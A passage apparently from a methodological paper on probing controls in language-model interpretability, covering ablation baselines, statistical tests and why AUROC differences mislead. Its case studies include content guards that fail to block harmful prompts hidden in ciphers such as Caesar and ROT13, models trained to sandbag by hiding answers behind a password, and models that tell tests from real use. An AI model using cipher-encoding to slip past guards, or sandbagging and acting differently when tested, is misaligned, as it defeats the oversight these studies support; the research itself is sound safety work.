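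On the parity and permutation tasks, removing a single direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the full set lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets of the same size lowered it by at most 4%. Removing single directions had therefore badly underestimated how much the networks relied on this information. The comparison was less clean on brackets, because the procedure removed 100 of the 128 dimensions in every network, and removing random sets of that size lowered performance by 31% to 64%.

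The procedure often reached its limit before the probes fell to chance. In two larger pretrained models, erasure was complete in only 4 of 16 cases. Linear erasure also leaves non-linear traces. In one network trained on parity, 23 deletions brought a new probe down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, yet the network still solved the task. The random sets control for the number of directions but not for what else the chosen directions carry. A large loss therefore shows that the network needed those directions, but leaves some doubt about whether it needed the property.

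A model already at chance cannot serve as the control for an ablation experiment, because its accuracy has no room to fall. The control has to be the capable model with random directions removed. Zhang and colleagues name ablation as the next step for their content guards, to test whether removing the probe's direction changes the verdict. If the guard still blocked harmful prompts after the ablation, they would need to refit the probe before concluding that the verdict doesn't depend on the harmful content, because that content might still affect the verdict through another direction.

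## When the control itself shows structure

Sometimes a probe finds a signal in a trained model that fails the task. The model may have more of the ability than its answers suggest, or the probe may be responding to something other than the ability, in which case its score on the capable model is also in doubt.

### A cipher the guard could not read

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of harmful prompts that the probe marked as decoded but the guard did not block. In their first analysis, the highest rate was 0.77, for Llama Guard 3 on a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Three encodings on WildGuard had rates of 0.76, 0.69 and 0.66. The guards' base models never decoded any of these four encodings.

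In all four cases, the apparent decoding rate was high and the guard blocked nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the results would look the same for the most publishable finding, a guard that understood three quarters of the harmful prompts and approved every one. Such a guard would have a serious but probably fixable fault. The team had originally built the study around the Caesar result.

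A guard that cannot read the cipher would produce the same numbers. It would not block text that looks like gibberish, so its block rate would be zero. The decoding rate can be high even if the probe has only a weak signal. In the study's standard setting, a harmful prompt counts as decoded if it scores higher than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, so random scores would give a rate of 0.25. Prompt length alone, which separates harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.654, would raise the rate to about 0.45 if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

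The decoded-but-not-blocked rate is roughly the decoding rate multiplied by one minus the block rate. If the probe wrongly counts 77% of prompts as decoded, the rate will be about 13% for an encoding that the guard blocks 83% of the time and 77% for one that it never blocks. False positives therefore inflate the rate most for the encodings where the guard appears to fail most often.

The zero block rate is also some evidence against the idea that Llama Guard 3 can read the Caesar cipher. On the three encodings that passed all the probe screens on both guards, Llama Guard 3 blocked between 65 and 92 of the 100 harmful prompts, and WildGuard blocked between 71 and 75. If Llama Guard 3 could read the Caesar cipher, it would have to treat the Caesar prompts quite differently from the disguised prompts it could demonstrably read.

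### Questions the model does not know

Dingeto's recognition probe did somewhat better than guessing on questions the models did not know, scoring 28% to 40% where guessing would score 25%. In one later test, the baseline for unknown questions was 35%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 41%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the excess there.

The definition of "unknown" may explain part of the structure. Dingeto counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options, which means four times when there are four options. This keeps lucky guesses out of the known set, but it puts partly known questions in the unknown set. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time would get at least one of four independent attempts wrong 34% of the time.

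A few such questions would be enough. Suppose the probe finds the right option 85% of the time on partly known questions and 25% of the time on the rest. If one in six "unknown" questions is partly known, the baseline is

(1/6) × 0.85 + (5/6) × 0.25 = 0.35.

For a baseline of 0.40, one in four would have to be partly known.

The wording of the options could also contribute. For one model that Dingeto had trained to hide its answers, a text-only decoder found the right option 30% of the time, although this was on questions the model knew. For the same model, a recognition direction taken from the original model instead of the sandbagging one found 82% of the hidden answers but only 21% of the unknown ones. This counts against partial knowledge as an explanation, because a direction that finds most hidden answers should also find some partly known ones.

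The source of the excess matters for the unlearning results, because recognition in Gemma-2-9B fell only to about this baseline after RMU. If the baseline includes partly known questions, reaching it doesn't show that no knowledge is left. Dingeto's stricter analysis, which chooses the layer without using the test questions, is more reassuring. Recognition after RMU was 30.0%, below the baseline of 33.9%, and the remaining signal was not significant in a permutation test (*p* = 0.086).

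### Paths too long to follow

Villuri and colleagues designed their maze task so that the proposed final position alone could not reveal whether it was correct. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as two units right and one unit down, and the model must say whether the proposed position is where the ant ends up. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps. A probe given only the proposed position had an AUROC of 0.500.

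Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the probe's AUROC was 0.581 and the YES–NO margin's was 0.538. Villuri and colleagues classify this as absence and write that the probe "correctly reports nothing to find".

That description doesn't fit the results. If half of the 1,600 trials had a true answer and the trials were independent, the standard error at chance is 0.014 and the 95% band runs from 0.47 to 0.53. The probe is 5.6 standard errors above chance, and the margin is 2.6 above. Searching over layers can't account for the probe's score, because the best of 64 independent probes on noise would exceed 0.55 less than 5% of the time.

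The trials are not fully independent, since the same positions recur, and pooled cross-validation scores vary more than the formula predicts. But 0.581 would fall inside the band only if the 1,600 trials carried as little information as about 200 independent ones. The margin's score is less secure, because it would fall inside if the trials were equivalent to fewer than about 900 independent ones.

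Villuri and colleagues use "absence" in a narrower sense, to mean that the probe scores no higher than the margin does. Even that is doubtful here. The gap of 0.043 is about 2.1 standard errors if the two scores are independent, and more if they are positively correlated, as they probably are because they come from the same trials. The small model evidently has a weak signal about where the ant ends up.

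### Small models and early checkpoints

Research on evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from real use, has also found models that perform at floor but carry a signal a probe can read. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) probed 11 models on 400 prompts, half from tests and half from real use, and also asked the models to classify the prompts.

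| Model | Probe AUROC, best layer | Accuracy when asked (%) | Usable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.873 | 50.8 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5 | 100 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7 | 100 |

A researcher studying the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model might well choose one of the two smaller Qwen models as a negative control, since both performed at chance on the task. But both scored higher on the probe than the 14-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest probe score of all 11 models, but its accuracy is hard to interpret because two fifths of its responses contained no usable answer.

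Manek reports the best layer without correcting for the search across layers. With 400 prompts, the best of 64 independent layers would exceed 0.59 by chance about 5% of the time. That could explain the Gemma model's score, but not scores of 0.79 or 0.87.

Prompt format is a more likely cause. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that, on the same benchmark, prompt length predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.584 and the number of special characters with 0.598, compared with 0.816 for the probe. The paper concludes that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than spurious correlations, but these baselines rule out only two simple cues. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), probes no longer generalised when the formats of test and deployment prompts were swapped. Neither study tested the small models in the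 table, so format is a plausible but unproven explanation for their scores.

Early checkpoints offer the clearest evidence that partial ability can precede success. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten algorithmic problems, including binary addition. On several tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute and then dropped abruptly. Before the loss dropped on addition, linear probes could already read the carry (the 1 that moves to the next column when a sum is too large for one digit) from early positions in the answer, and did so better than the same probes on a random-weight network.

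Naidu and colleagues then removed the carry direction from networks that had learned 16-bit addition. The loss rose from less than one billionth to 0.031, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. The finished network therefore depends on that direction. The experiment doesn't show that the earlier, failing network was already using its carries. Many of the early features also became harder to read after the drop, possibly because the network had changed how it represented them. A checkpoint from before the drop would still be a bad negative control for a probe that reads carries.

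### Separating the explanations

Four explanations could account for a signal in a model that fails the task:

- Surface leakage: a feature of the text, such as length or format, happens to correlate with the label.
- Partial ability: the model computes part of the answer, or computes it too weakly to answer correctly.
- Pass-through: the input already contains the property, and the layers carry it along, as random layers also do.
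- Layer selection: the researcher searched many layers and reported a lucky score.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the signal under four tests.

| Test | Surface leakage | Partial ability | Pass-through | Layer selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the layer, then score new examples | Remains | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Match positive and negative examples on the suspected cue | Disappears | Remains | Remains | No clear prediction |
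| Probe the embeddings or a random-weight network | Usually remains | Disappears | Remains | No clear prediction |
| Make the task harder without changing the format | Remains | Weakens | Remains | No clear prediction |

Testing the probe on new examples separates layer selection from the other three explanations. Matching examples on the cue separates surface leakage from partial ability and pass-through. Testing a random-weight network then separates partial ability from pass-through. Changing the difficulty is a useful second check on partial ability, especially if the researcher hasn't identified the cue.

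Researchers can match examples only on cues they have thought of, but a text classifier can find others. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* therefore uses both shuffled labels and a text classifier based on short character sequences. In a separate experiment, Villuri and colleagues used probes on models' activations to predict whether the conclusions the models wrote were correct. With strict labels for the 4-billion-parameter model, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.818, but ten features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.947, so the text alone could explain the probes' success. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text.

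Changing a prompt's content while keeping its form tests surface leakage more directly. *False Sense of Security* (2025) replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probe accuracy fell by 60 to 90 points on the edited prompts, which the paper attributes to reliance on superficial patterns. That conclusion follows if the correct label for the edited prompts was "harmless". But the paper also predicts that a probe that understood harmfulness would do worse on them, which makes sense only if the correct label was still "harmful". The design is sound, but researchers who use it need to state which label they count as correct for the edited prompts.

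Another option is to train the probe with a label for cases where the answer is missing. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of models that read diagrams, probes had to identify the colour of a node labelled A. On some patches of the image they were 100% accurate because they decoded whatever colour was there, whether or not the node was A. The study fixed this by adding diagrams with no node A to the training data, labelled "not applicable".

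### What remains undecided

For the Caesar cipher, the permutation test corrected for the search over layers, and the length-matched test controlled for total prompt length. Partial decoding is unlikely because the base model failed on every prompt and there was almost no item memory on undecodable encodings. The most likely remaining explanation is some other trace in the encoded text. Word length is a candidate because a Caesar cipher normally leaves spaces in place, but ROT13 (a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13) and Atbash (which reverses the alphabet) also normally keep the spaces, and neither passed the length-matched test on Llama Guard 3.

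Luck is also possible, since the study tested many encodings. If 12 undecodable encodings each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 46% of the time. But the Caesar cipher beat all 200 shuffles, and the chance that one of 12 would do that is only about 6%. Testing new prompts in the same cipher would show whether the signal is real. On WildGuard, the significance of the three false findings was fragile because it depended on the number of length groups. None of the likely explanations involves decoding, so the original finding fails under all of them.

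Dingeto's baseline is harder to explain. Choosing the layer without the test questions gave baselines of 0.339 and 0.360 in two settings and 0.200 in a third, so layer selection isn't the whole explanation. Partial knowledge and the wording of the options are both still possible explanations. Sorting the unknown questions by how many rotations the model answered correctly would help separate them. If partial knowledge is the cause, the excess should come mainly from questions with two or three correct answers out of four, whereas wording could raise the score even on questions the model always gets wrong. Testing a text-only decoder on the same questions would show how much wording can explain.

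In the maze task, the proposed position cannot give away the answer, and layer selection is too weak an explanation. Simple pass-through is also unlikely. Suppose each activation were the sum of one part that depends on the path and another that depends on the proposed position. Each position is true as often as it is false, so if each path also appears equally often with true and false positions, a linear probe's average score would be the same for both classes. For the probe to do better, the network must combine the path and the position in a way that is not just a sum.

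Partial ability best explains the structure in the control. The probe's AUROC was higher, at 0.704, on paths of two or three steps. A 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family had a margin AUROC of 0.799 on the same kind of task, although it answered only 52.5% of questions correctly.

The small model might track the ant's position imprecisely, or it might only detect that the path contains more left moves than right ones and that the proposed position is on the left. The second strategy uses a superficial cue that is also part of the correct calculation, so surface leakage and partial ability are not always distinct. Researchers could test for this strategy by choosing false positions that lie in the same direction from the origin as the true ones. They could also probe a random-weight network to see whether the signal depends on training.

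### Discard, raise the threshold or call it unmeasured

Discarding the finding is the safest response when the control shows that a probe can score just as well without the ability. Zhang and colleagues gave up the Caesar result but kept the cipher as a control, where its high score helped set the threshold. *Excess Separability* goes further and issues no verdict when the suspect and reference texts come from different periods, because a classifier could tell them apart without access to the model. But discarding can throw out a valid finding if the control has the information after all. The probe for logical validity would have failed this test because it scored high on the model that answered YES to everything.

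Raising the threshold keeps only results well above the control. This works when several controls share the same spurious signal and that signal is about as strong in the capable case. Nadaf counts a layer as containing the answer only if the answer is among the probe's top ten predictions at least 10% of the time and at least five percentage points more often than in the control task.

A stricter probe can make one claim safer while making another look stronger. Zhang and colleagues also looked for prompts that a guard had blocked without decoding, which would suggest that the guard reacts to the mere appearance of an encoding. At the standard setting, they found at most 4 such prompts in 100 on each reported encoding. When they prevented the probe from recognising its training prompts, it counted fewer prompts as decoded, so the number apparently blocked without decoding rose to 7–26 in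 100, depending on the encoding.

Calling a case unmeasured avoids treating a failed measurement as evidence of absence, but it can leave a study with little to report. Zhang and colleagues classified 16 of 19 encodings as unmeasured on Llama Guard 3 and 15 on WildGuard. The label fits the ciphers, where the probe gave no trustworthy reading, but not the maze task, where the probe detected a signal and only its source is uncertain.

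### Why AUROCs do not subtract

The remaining response is to subtract the control's score from the capable model's and treat the difference as the real signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this with controls for one known confound, the position of a hidden state in the model's reasoning. One control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so a probe can beat chance on it only by using position. Subtracting this control's AUROC is a reasonable way to show that the real probe outperforms one that relies on position alone, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

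Treating the difference as the strength of the real signal assumes that the excesses over 0.5 add up, which isn't always possible because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Dingeto built two detectors of whether a model was hiding an answer, one based on its activations and one on its outputs. For a model that needed a password, their AUROCs were 0.892 and 0.845. Adding the two excesses to 0.5 would predict 1.237 for a combined detector, but its actual AUROC was 0.929.

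Suppose a spurious cue and a real signal are independent, both are normally distributed with equal spread in the two classes, and a probe combines them in the best possible way. Let *z* be the value for which the cumulative normal distribution Φ(*z*) equals the AUROC. Then

*z*(combined)² = *z*(cue)² + *z*(real)².

If the control measures only the cue and the capable model has both, this gives the AUROC that the real signal would have alone. A difference of 0.10 can then correspond to very different signals:

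| Control | Capable model | Difference | Real signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the last row, subtraction would suggest a weak signal with an AUROC of 0.60, but the real signal alone would score 0.90. Subtraction is roughly right when the cue and the real signal are both weak and shift the same score by fixed amounts. For example, if each alone gives an AUROC of 0.60, the combined AUROC is 0.69, close to the 0.70 that addition predicts.

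Subtraction produces different errors when the real signal and the cue are related in other ways. If they carry the same information, the capable model may score no higher than the control, in which case subtraction gives zero. If the capable model only represents the cue more clearly than the control does, subtraction gives a positive number even though the probe has found no sign of the ability.

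If researchers know which cue raised the control's score, they can compare only examples that match on that cue instead of subtracting the control's score. They can also train one classifier on the cue alone and another on the cue plus the probe's score, then test whether the second does better on new examples. If they don't know the cue, they can't use either method, so they should report both scores and not treat the difference as a measure of ability.
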